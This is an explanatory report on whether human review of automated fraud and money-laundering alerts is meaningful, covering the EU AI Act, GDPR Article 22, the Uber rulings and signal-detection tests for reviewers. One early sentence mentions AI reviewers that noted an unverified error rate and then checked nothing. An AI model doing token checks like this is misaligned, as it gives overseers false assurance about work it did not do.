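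Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, although banks can do much of this under their existing financial rules. Some deployers, including banks that use AI to score consumers for credit, must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment must describe how often the deployer intends to use the system and how it will arrange human oversight. If deployers gave figures for both, a regulator could compare the expected cases with the available reviewers. The Commission has published a draft template and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

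### Awareness of automation bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the clause on automation bias, which they believe is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The clause requires the provider to enable people to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system. A provider might try to meet this requirement with a paragraph in the manual, but an analyst could remember that paragraph and still close a true alert because the software gave it a low score. Similarly, Lijo's AI reviewers often noted that the error rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

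Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a lighter workload can reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it. Article 14's clause on automation bias mentions only awareness, so it leaves out such measures. The clause also binds only the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions, even though many causes of the bias, such as the workload and the working environment, are under the deployer's control. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, because Article 26's requirements for competence, training and support have to be read together with Article 14.

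They also argue that a warning is not enough. Because Article 14 requires effective oversight, they think a provider must find out whether its measures work, and they read the clause as requiring measures that make the bias less likely. This reading is sensible, but a provider could fairly reply that legislators wrote "aware" and could have written something stronger.

Even the stricter reading would be hard to enforce, because no one can prove from a single wrong decision that bias caused it. Re-creating the review process in an experiment would usually cost too much, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine reviewers' training and the time stamps on their decisions. Time stamps would be useful evidence about an alert queue, because if analysts average 5.7 minutes on files that need 20, an expert can criticise the process without knowing which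 closures were wrong.

Judging individual decisions requires a correct answer to compare them with, and people may disagree about what that is. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider treats a selection rate for women below 80% of the men's rate as a sign of unfairness. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, but a human overseer might reasonably see nothing wrong. Whether a transaction is "suspicious" is at least as open to interpretation as whether a hiring decision is unfair.

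Over-reliance is the only bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore design systems that encourage people to reject the output too often. They suggest legislators may have accepted this because they preferred some human errors to a shift of power towards machines. In an alert queue, where rejecting the output means closing the alert, such a system would make analysts more likely to miss crimes.

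### The case for open-ended standards

The Act relies on technical documents called harmonised standards, and providers who follow them are presumed to comply. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard on human oversight to refer to current research on automation bias instead of fixing a set of measures. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence as it improves. They write that testing each oversight process for bias might be the "gold standard", but that legislators will have little desire to require it everywhere. A cheaper option is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

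Open-ended wording also suits alert volume better than a numerical rule would. A rule of 20 minutes per alert would be too long for the sixth identical alert about a food stall's weekend takings and far too short for bunq's flower trader. A bank could meet a limit on alerts per analyst by raising its thresholds to generate fewer alerts.

A vague duty, however, gives a compliance officer little to cite in an argument about money. A legal minimum would have made U.S. Bank's anti-money-laundering officer harder to ignore. A workable compromise might be to require each deployer to set its own figure for review time, justify it and check it against results. US examiners already expect banks to do much the same for alert thresholds.

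### Dates of application

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. High-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and policing.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, for example as a safety component.

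The delay occurred partly because the standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

### Why most bank monitoring falls outside the Act's high-risk rules

Article 14 will still not cover most fraud and money-laundering monitoring after December 2027. Annex III's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and the closest entry, point 5(b), covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score, with an exception for AI used to detect financial fraud.

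That exception has limited effect because it only removes fraud systems from an entry about credit. A model that detects stolen cards does not assess whether anyone can repay a loan, so it would fall outside point 5(b) anyway. Nothing else in the Annex covers a bank's ordinary monitoring of payments. Recital 58, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, likewise states that AI systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk.

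The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the fraud-detection exception to point 5(b) applies only if detecting fraud is the system's main intended use, as with a tool that spots forged identity documents. The exception still applies if the bank later uses the tool's output in a credit assessment.

The exception does not cover systems that detect money laundering, because the Commission does not regard money laundering as financial fraud. These systems still fall outside point 5(b) as long as they do not assess creditworthiness. A bank that used one "customer risk" system both to detect laundering and to decide on loans could bring the whole system into the high-risk category.

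The entry on life and health insurance, by contrast, has no fraud exception. A system that prices these policies is therefore high-risk even if it also detects fraud, unless the fraud feature is really a separate system.

The list includes some AI that police use to profile people when detecting or investigating crimes. A bank monitors payments to meet its own legal duties, so it is hard to describe it as acting on behalf of the police. Following Recital 59, the European Commission also excludes financial intelligence units, which receive banks' reports, when these units carry out administrative analysis under anti-money-laundering law. AI could therefore process a suspicion at the bank and again at the intelligence unit before it reached a police system that Article 14 covers.

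Some older monitoring software may not count as AI under the Act. The definition requires a system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. U.S. Bank's 22 queries probably would not have met this definition, although they were a main source of its alerts.

Under the draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so a provider cannot avoid that category merely by promising that a person will review the output. The law requires human oversight once a system is classified as high-risk. A narrower exemption covers listed systems that perform only minor or preparatory tasks. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this exemption because providers assess for themselves whether it applies, and because a system meant only to support a human decision can still sway it through automation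 bias.

The Commission presented the guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them and that even a final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission appears not to have issued a final version by late November. The main conclusion does not depend on a final version, because the Annex itself is law and has no entry for payment monitoring.

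Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Article 14 may therefore protect a welfare claimant whom an AI system flags for repayment, but it usually will not protect a bank customer whose account a similar system freezes.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people, including bank customers, the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that Uber was fined €825 million under this article.

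The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as an example of what a law might authorise. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

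Article 22 applies at only some stages of handling an alert. An alert waiting in a queue does not yet affect the customer much, but a frozen or closed account can leave them unable to pay rent. Article 22 also does not help when an analyst closes a true alert unread, because only the customer could complain under it, and a customer who is laundering money has no reason to.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to argue that a decision was not "solely" automated. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score estimating how likely a person was to repay, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about the contract. Otherwise there could be a gap in the customer's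 legal protection, because the bank would not know how the score worked and the agency would claim that it had made no decision.

Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment broadly, so that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on the machine's result, even when the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. An organisation could therefore satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, with trained overseers who know about automation bias, and still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

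Suppose a bank's software recommends 1,000 account closures a month, and a reviewer with two minutes for each approves 990. The reviewer's formal authority would not settle whether the software made those decisions. But SCHUFA concerned a score that passed from one company to another, so a court might treat a score that stays within one bank differently. The reviewer could also have been right to approve all 990. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that it is almost impossible to prove from outside the bank whether a human really decided.

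### Customer decisions under the EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation

A more specific rule will apply to banks from 10 July 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), usually called the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, binds firms directly, whereas the earlier directive worked through national laws that differed from country to country. Article 76, titled *Processing of personal data* (2024), allows firms to take decisions that result from automated processes or AI, on certain conditions. Some decisions need "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision":

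- starting, refusing or continuing a business relationship with a customer;
- carrying out or refusing an occasional transaction, which means one for somebody who has no continuing relationship with the firm;
- increasing or decreasing the checks the firm makes on a customer.

The customer can also obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a suspicion report.

The list does not include closing an alert or filing a report. It also does not seem to cover holding a payment from an existing account holder, because that payment is part of a continuing relationship. Article 76 requires meaningful human intervention if the food-stall owner's bank closes the account, but probably not if it blocks a single transfer. For a blocked transfer, the owner would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only if the block affects them significantly enough.

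The third item could create a lot of work. Suppose the invented bank has two million customers, and each month its software proposes more or fewer checks for 1% of them. At 20 minutes each, those 20,000 proposals would take about 6,700 hours a month. The bank's 40 analysts have only 4,800 hours a month for all their work. Many proposals would need less than 20 minutes, but a legal duty to intervene meaningfully can overload the people who have to carry it out. The Regulation does not define "meaningful" or specify how long a meaningful intervention takes.

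Article 76 also requires a person to review the decision before software increases the checks on an honest customer or relaxes them for a launderer who has learned to appear ordinary, so it is one of the few provisions that guard against both errors.

Article 11 of the Regulation requires firms to give their compliance functions adequate resources, including staff and technology, in proportion to the firm's size, nature and risks. Article 9 requires the new EU Authority for Anti-Money Laundering (AMLA) to issue guidelines by 10 July 2026 on how firms should decide the extent of their internal controls, particularly the staff they allocate to compliance. Because the guidelines are meant to set out the elements a firm should consider, they are better suited to a list of factors than to a ratio of analysts to alerts.

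### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". EU courts have had to read the word "meaningful" into Article 22 of the EU GDPR.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained how it would apply this in draft guidance of March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, the person involved should:

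- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

The person should apply these criteria to every decision about an individual. Checking a sample is not enough, because the decisions outside it get no human involvement. The ICO does not count designing the system as involvement either. A manager who reviews last month's results may be doing useful oversight, of the kind Baum and Laux call asynchronous, but the review does not make last month's decisions less automated.

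The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. The ICO lists an automatic freeze on a bank account over possible fraud among its examples of potentially significant decisions. If software freezes the account and an analyst reviews it the next day, the analyst may correct a mistake, but the freeze was still an automated decision.

The ICO also distinguishes making a decision from mechanically applying a rule that a person has already set, such as a shop refusing certain payment cards. On that view, a bank that holds every transfer above a fixed amount might not be making an automated decision about anyone, but a bank that holds transfers because of a customer's risk score would be.

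A UK bank can still automate its decisions if it tells people about each decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. For automated decisions, the bank also cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a simplified legal ground for purposes that include crime prevention, so it would need another.

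This gives an understaffed bank an honest alternative to nominal review. Suppose its software freezes 2,000 accounts a month. Properly reviewing each case before the freeze, at 20 minutes each, would take about 670 hours. If the bank instead acknowledges that the freezes are automated and reviews only those that customers contest, it needs about 67 hours, assuming one customer in ten contests. However, innocent customers who don't complain get no review, and those who do must wait without their money.

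The guidance is still unfinished. The consultation ended on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from the Information Commission's Office, still described the guidance as "forthcoming". The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which suggests that many will have to change their practices if the final guidance keeps the criteria.

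### US programme and staffing duties

US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 22. Its rules on bank monitoring mostly concern whether the bank finds and reports crime. A bank must run an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, independent testing, training and a named person in charge. The duty to employ enough staff for the volume of alerts comes largely from how examiners and FinCEN interpret those requirements.

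Since the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, the statute has also said that banks should direct more attention and resources towards higher-risk customers than lower-risk ones. A bank can use this to defend a higher threshold for salary accounts, but not a limit like U.S. Bank's, which suppressed alerts however suspicious they were.

Recent federal clarifications on contacting customers (September 2026) and documenting decisions not to file (October 2025) should reduce the work on each case. But a bank that stops documenting those decisions also loses a record that would help an examiner tell whether a case was closed carefully, as the notes on bunq's alerts helped the Dutch central bank do.

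New York goes further than federal law. Part 504 of the state financial regulator's rules, in force since 2017, requires banks and certain other firms under its supervision to:

- set out how staff investigate alerts and who decides what to report;
- keep analysing whether their rules and thresholds still make sense;
- provide funding for the monitoring programme;
- have qualified people to run it, including people to review alerts and decide on them.

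By 15 April each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that the programme complied in the previous year. Executives who sign have a reason to ask about the backlog beforehand, and they would find it hard to claim later that staffing was someone else's responsibility.

The regulator's 2015 proposal would have explicitly banned firms from changing a monitoring programme because they lacked the resources to review its alerts. This would have outlawed U.S. Bank's practice. The final rule dropped the ban and instead requires firms to document any area that needs material improvement and their plans to fix it. This weaker requirement avoids punishing a firm that temporarily raises a threshold while it hires staff, but it relies on the firm to admit that it has a problem.

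### Whom each rule protects

| Rule | Error it mainly guards against | Wording that bears on staff or time |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (most bank monitoring excluded) | Harm to the people an AI system affects | "Commensurate" measures, "necessary support" |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Wrongly accusing a customer | None |
| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Article 76(5) | Wrongly accusing a customer, and wrongly relaxing checks | "Meaningful human intervention" |
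| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Articles 9 and 11 | Missing a crime | Adequate staff and technology |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Wrongly accusing a customer | "Meaningful" involvement, in every decision under the draft guidance |
| US federal programme rules | Missing a crime | Adequate staff for the volume of alerts |
| New York, Part 504 | Missing a crime | Funding, qualified reviewers and yearly certification |

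A bank short of analysts could satisfy either kind of rule alone by making only one kind of mistake. It would rarely breach Article 22 if it closed doubtful alerts unread, because no customer would suffer, and it would be fairly safe from a charge of missing crime if it reported every doubtful customer. Only a bank subject to both kinds of rule has a legal reason to distinguish criminal customers from innocent ones, which takes reviewers with enough time.

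A customer whose account a bank closes by mistake will notice and can complain, but one whom the bank wrongly reports will usually never know, because the bank must keep the report secret. Reports would be useless against real launderers without this secrecy, but it also means that the law gives an overworked bank little reason to hold back a report it has not properly considered.

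## How courts and data protection authorities tell real review from token review

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only "solely" automated decisions, so a company may escape it by showing that a person took part. Courts and regulators must then determine whether that person made any difference, usually from the company's own description of its procedures. The ride-hailing company Uber has faced this question repeatedly in the Netherlands, where it has its European headquarters, over drivers whom its software flagged for fraud. Two courts disagreed about the same review process, and in 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for suspensions that nobody had reviewed beforehand.

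Uber's process was much like a bank's fraud monitoring. Its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, gives two examples of grounds for suspension: taking unnecessary detours that inflated the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. A flag could temporarily suspend a driver's account. Uber's risk team was then supposed to investigate and decide whether to close the account permanently.

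### The 2021 ruling on Uber's two-person review

Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for fraud took the company to the Amsterdam District Court, arguing that software had made the decision. Uber replied that the software only raised a signal, which a specialised team then investigated using internal protocols and its own experience, and that two of the team's employees had to agree before an account could be closed. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention in March 2021, the law firm De Clercq reports.

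The court based this view on Uber's description of its review, which the drivers had not contested, rather than on an examination of how carefully the two employees had worked. EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, explains that Dutch civil procedure treats a statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it.

In April 2021 the same court ordered Uber to reinstate another group of drivers within a week because it regarded their dismissals as solely automated, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had offered no defence, and the court ruled by default. In both cases the court accepted the only account it had of the review, so neither ruling is good evidence of what Uber's staff did.

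A rule that two people must agree before a driver's account is closed can protect drivers, but only if the two judge independently. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, recognises 70% of wrong flags. Since either can block the closure, two independent reviewers would miss only 9% of wrong flags. If the second reviewer defers to the first, the pair will miss 30%.

### The 2023 appeal

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers, finding that Uber had closed their accounts through automated processing alone and had infringed Article 22.

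Uber still relied on its two reviewers and added that its protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output. The court wanted evidence that they had done so. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary on a labour-information site, Uber claimed that staff in Kraków had investigated every case manually, but did not show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

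The court looked for several kinds of evidence and did not find them:

- **The reviewers' contribution.** Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions.
- **The reviewers' qualifications.** Uber did not make clear what training or knowledge they had.
- **Contact with the driver.** The court saw no sign that Uber had spoken to the three drivers or let them give their side.
- **Examples of review affecting an outcome.** Uber gave no cases, and no numbers, in which the team had talked to a temporarily blocked driver and then decided whether to close the account.

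In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, an academic commentary on the judgment, Metikoš (2023) traces the word "symbolic" to guidelines from European data protection authorities, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Uber's reviewers apparently had that authority on paper, since either of them could stop a closure, but the court was asking whether they had ever used it.

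This standard is demanding because a company could lose for keeping poor records even if its staff had worked carefully. But only the company can keep those records, and a driver in London cannot know what two employees in Kraków read before they agreed. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden University law blog, include the question of whether the judgment partly reversed the burden of proof, which in Dutch law normally falls on whoever makes a claim. At the least, the court expected Uber to support its description with facts once the drivers disputed it.

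The court decided three cases about ride-hailing drivers that day, and summaries sometimes confuse them. Metikoš cites the account closures as case ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793, but WageIndicator lists them under number 796. WageIndicator also concludes that every case involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts its own description of the court's reasoning. BDK Advokati reports that three drivers won on this point, and Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, also reports that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence.

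### The driver Uber had interviewed

The fourth driver lost, and nobody disputed Uber's statement that it had held a personal interview with this driver before closing the account. The court considered the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible. Uber's message to the fourth driver had also described the conduct behind the decision, while its messages to the other three gave no specific details.

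An interview is better evidence of real review than a second signature because it is hard to hold one without a person spending time on the case. It can also produce information that the software lacks, such as a closed road that explains a detour. A reviewer who only rereads the data behind the flag has little basis for disagreeing with it.

An interview proves fairly little about the quality of a review. An employee could read out the accusation, note the denial and close the account as planned. The court decided only that a person had plausibly been involved. That doesn't establish that the driver had committed fraud or that the interviewer would have noticed a software error.

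Banks cannot always produce this kind of evidence. A fraud team can phone a customer about a blocked payment, and the call may well settle the matter. A money-laundering analyst can also ask the customer about the facts, but must not disclose that a report exists, so the customer cannot respond to the suspicion itself. In those cases, the bank would have to rely more on the analyst's notes.

### What drivers gain by proving that review was token

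The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind solely automated decisions about them. The Court of Appeal read this right narrowly, so that it does not apply when a human reviewer took a real part in the decision. The three drivers could therefore demand an explanation, but the fourth could not.

For the three drivers, Uber had to disclose the factors in the decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level. The company objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. Banks could make the same objection, since a customer who knew the exact thresholds could stay below them. The court accepted that trade secrets deserve protection but found they did not justify withholding everything.

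Under the narrow reading, drivers have a right to an explanation only if the review was token, but they may need information about the review to prove that it was. Metikoš would prefer a broader rule, since software can have a decisive influence even when a person makes the final decision. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for an explanation although the decision was not fully automated. The SCHUFA judgment, which came eight months after the Uber appeal, probably reduces this problem by widening what counts as an automated decision.

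In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not complied with the order to give two of the drivers an explanation. It ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case.

### The 2026 fine

In its August 2026 decision, the Dutch data protection authority examined Uber's temporary suspensions and a separate system for drivers with low customer ratings. The suspensions came before the review that the courts had examined, which Uber carried out before permanently closing an account for fraud.

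| Decision | Step in question | Evidence that a person took part | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| District Court, March 2021 | Permanent closure for fraud | Uber's uncontested description of a two-person review | Meaningful human intervention |
| Court of Appeal, April 2023 | Permanent closure for fraud | An interview with one driver, and no adequate evidence for the other three | Solely automated for three of the four drivers |
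| Data protection authority, August 2026 | Temporary suspension for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanent closure for persistently low ratings | None | Solely automated |

The investigation began in France, where the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of 171 drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, passed the case to its Dutch counterpart. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. It notes that a blocked driver can no longer earn money through the platform, so even a temporary suspension affected drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

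The fine was €824.99 million, for events between 2018 and 2022. That is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half the legal maximum of 4%. The fine also covered Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions, and the published summary does not divide the sum between the two violations, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The total is therefore a poor guide to what a bank would pay for token review alone.

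Uber called the fine disproportionate. It said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent closures, which a person always reviewed first. It also told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", as ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) reports. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

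Uber added that few drivers were affected, saying that 126 in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers only one year of a five-year period and leaves out fraud suspensions. The authority has published no count of its own, so the number of fraud suspensions remains unknown.

Uber had appealed the decision by 8 October 2026, and no court had given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Large GDPR fines are often challenged or annulled. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis in which close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced fines was either under challenge or already annulled.

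### Review that comes after the harm

Uber's defence partly depends on the idea that a careful review soon after a suspension makes up for having none before it. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, rejected that idea: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, an analyst's review the next day likewise doesn't make up for the lack of human review before an automatic account freeze.

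It can be reasonable to act before a person reviews the case. If a system detects a stolen account, waiting for a reviewer may let the thief empty it. Acting first is harder to justify against a driver suspected of taking long detours, because a few more inflated fares would do limited damage and Uber could refund them. Similarly, a bank can justify holding one instant payment for an hour much more easily than freezing a customer's whole account over a doubtful score.

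How long a temporary suspension lasts also depends on review capacity. If only a reviewer can lift it, an innocent driver stays suspended for as long as the case waits in the queue. If software suspends 500 drivers a month, each extra day of backlog means those drivers, guilty and innocent, lose a combined 500 days of access to work. A company's suspensions might therefore grow from brief to long without any rule change, because flags increased faster than staff.

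Waiting time is therefore useful evidence. A regulator who accepts that some suspensions must come before review could still ask how long reviewers took to get to each case and how many drivers they reinstated. If they reinstated many drivers, but only after two weeks, the review was meaningful in that it changed outcomes, but it failed to prevent most of the harm.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. Companies would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could have made it. PPC Land suggests that the authority's analysis of Uber would have looked different under that text. The proposal is separate from the amendment that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

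### The Dutch authority's draft guidance

In March 2025, while its Uber case was still open, the authority began a consultation on what makes human intervention meaningful. According to PPC Land, the draft requires reviewers to have real power to overrule the algorithm and to use that power when a case calls for it.

Requiring reviewers to use their authority goes beyond most legal tests, which focus on what the reviewer could have done. It comes close to defining meaningful review by its results. An analyst with full authority who approves every wrong account closure would fail this requirement, however good the training and software.

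A job description or a working override button can prove that reviewers have the authority to overrule the software. It is much harder to check that they overrule it when they should, because the organisation has to know which of the software's decisions were wrong, and an ordinary case log does not contain that information.

The authority's research suggests that complaints will not fill this gap. In a survey it published in April 2026, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they can ask for a person to step in when software decides something about them. A bank that reviews only the decisions customers contest would therefore probably miss many of its mistakes, and few complaints would be weak evidence that its software is accurate.

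### What records can establish

Good records can show whether a human reviewer opened a case before the decision took effect, what they looked at, whether they contacted the person concerned and whether they ever disagreed with the software. This is enough to expose token review. In the 2023 appeal, the court ruled against Uber for lack of such evidence.

Records of this kind are less useful for showing that review works. Suppose software suspends 1,000 drivers and the reviewers correctly reinstate 20. They caught every mistake if only 20 suspensions were wrong, but missed 180 if 200 were wrong. In both cases the log would be identical, and the company could give a court 20 real examples of review changing an outcome.

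The Dutch central bank's case against bunq shows the risk of relying too much on the visible steps of a review. The review of the flower trader included a second person's agreement and contact with the trader, the same features that had persuaded a court in Uber's favour. The central bank still found it inadequate after reading the file. However, bunq may have overlooked a crime, whereas Uber's drivers complained of false accusations.

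The published accounts of the Uber decisions don't give the number of flags the risk team received, the time its members spent on each or the share of wrong flags they recognised. The first two figures would have been fairly easy to request. Suppose the team had ten people, each working 120 hours a month, and received 6,000 flags a month that each needed two reviewers. They would have 1,200 hours for 12,000 reviews, or six minutes per review, and a judge could ask how anyone investigates a driver's trips in that time. The share of wrong flags that reviewers recognise is harder to obtain because measuring it requires seeded cases.

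## How to test whether reviewers catch errors

An auditor can check human review against a list of requirements, such as training and a working override button, or give reviewers cases with known errors and count how many they catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places these methods at opposite ends of a range. Checklists take few resources, but ineffective oversight can pass them. Experiments measure whether oversight works, but they take far more resources, and their results may not apply in other workplaces.

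### Checklists and experiments

An auditor using a checklist for Article 14 of the AI Act might check whether overseers know that people tend to trust AI too much, have had adequate training and have a stop button. The invented bank could pass all three checks while its analysts spent 5.7 minutes on files that need 20. Auditors could add items, such as required skills or a maximum shift length, but Langer and colleagues point out that the list of possible items is endless.

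Checklists are more useful for finding failures in oversight than for showing that it works. A reviewer who cannot override the software cannot correct it, so a process can fail on one missing item. A process that passes every item has none of the listed faults, but it may have others.

In an experiment, staff oversee a system for a set period while researchers record whether the staff notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare two screen designs or two training courses. Running these experiments requires expertise, and nobody has settled how often an organisation should repeat them, for instance whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff.

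Langer and colleagues suggest, as one compromise, starting with a checklist and running an experiment only if the result is unclear. That would save money, but nominal review can clearly pass a checklist, in which case no experiment would follow. A bank would do better to run an experiment whenever the number of alerts per analyst rises sharply. Langer and colleagues also warn that organisations can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one, which is a good reason to set the pass mark before the test.

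### Sensitivity and decision threshold

Accuracy is a poor pass mark when nearly all alerts are harmless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts are true. A reviewer who closes all 1,000 catches no crime but is right about the 980 harmless alerts, for an accuracy of 98%. A colleague who catches 15 of the 20 and wrongly escalates 30 harmless alerts is right about 965, and scores only 96.5%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, avoids this problem by separating the two kinds of error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. In an alert queue, the signal is a true alert. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells true alerts from harmless ones, and the decision threshold (or response bias) is how much evidence the reviewer wants before escalating.

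Both can be calculated from the detection rate D, the share of true alerts that the reviewer escalates, and the false-escalation rate F, the share of harmless ones:

sensitivity = z(D) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × (z(D) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The colleague's detection rate of 75% gives 0.67, and the false-escalation rate of 3.1% (30 out of 980) gives −1.87. The sensitivity is therefore about 2.5 and the threshold 0.6. Someone who escalated alerts at random would have a sensitivity of zero. A threshold above zero means the reviewer leans towards closing alerts.

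| Reviewer | True alerts caught (of 20) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 980) | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated |
| Strict | 10 | 5 | 98.5% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| The colleague | 15 | 30 | 96.5% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Lenient | 18 | 101 | 89.7% | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Less able | 10 | 100 | 89.0% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

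The strict reviewer, the colleague and the lenient reviewer are almost equally good at recognising crime and differ only in how much evidence they require. The strict reviewer has the highest accuracy in the table but misses half the crimes. The less able reviewer also misses half, because this reviewer requires about as much evidence as the colleague but is much worse at telling the two kinds of alert apart.

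The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with the strict reviewer, the colleague catches five more crimes and escalates 25 more harmless alerts, which is worthwhile if missing a crime is worse than five unnecessary investigations. The lenient reviewer catches three more crimes than the colleague but escalates 71 more harmless alerts, or nearly 24 for each additional crime caught.

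Distinguishing a fall in sensitivity from a rise in threshold also helps a bank choose a remedy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that treats monitoring as signal detection, lists several obstacles to noticing evidence: poor interfaces, too little time to see it, and gaps in attention, motivation or training. If sensitivity falls, analysts probably need more time or better information. If the threshold rises, as in the low-prevalence effect, more time may do little, and the bank should look at its instructions, its targets and what analysts expect to find.

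Twenty true alerts are too few for a precise score. A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 could plausibly have a long-run detection rate from about 51% to 91%. The formulas also assume that the evidence for true and harmless alerts follows two bell curves of equal width, so a bank should report the raw counts as well.

### Agreement and override rates

Organisations often count how frequently reviewers disagree with the system because the figure is already in their logs. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI models that write, defend and test software, Ghanem (2026) proposes comparing this override rate with the system's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a system known to make mistakes isn't really reviewing its output.

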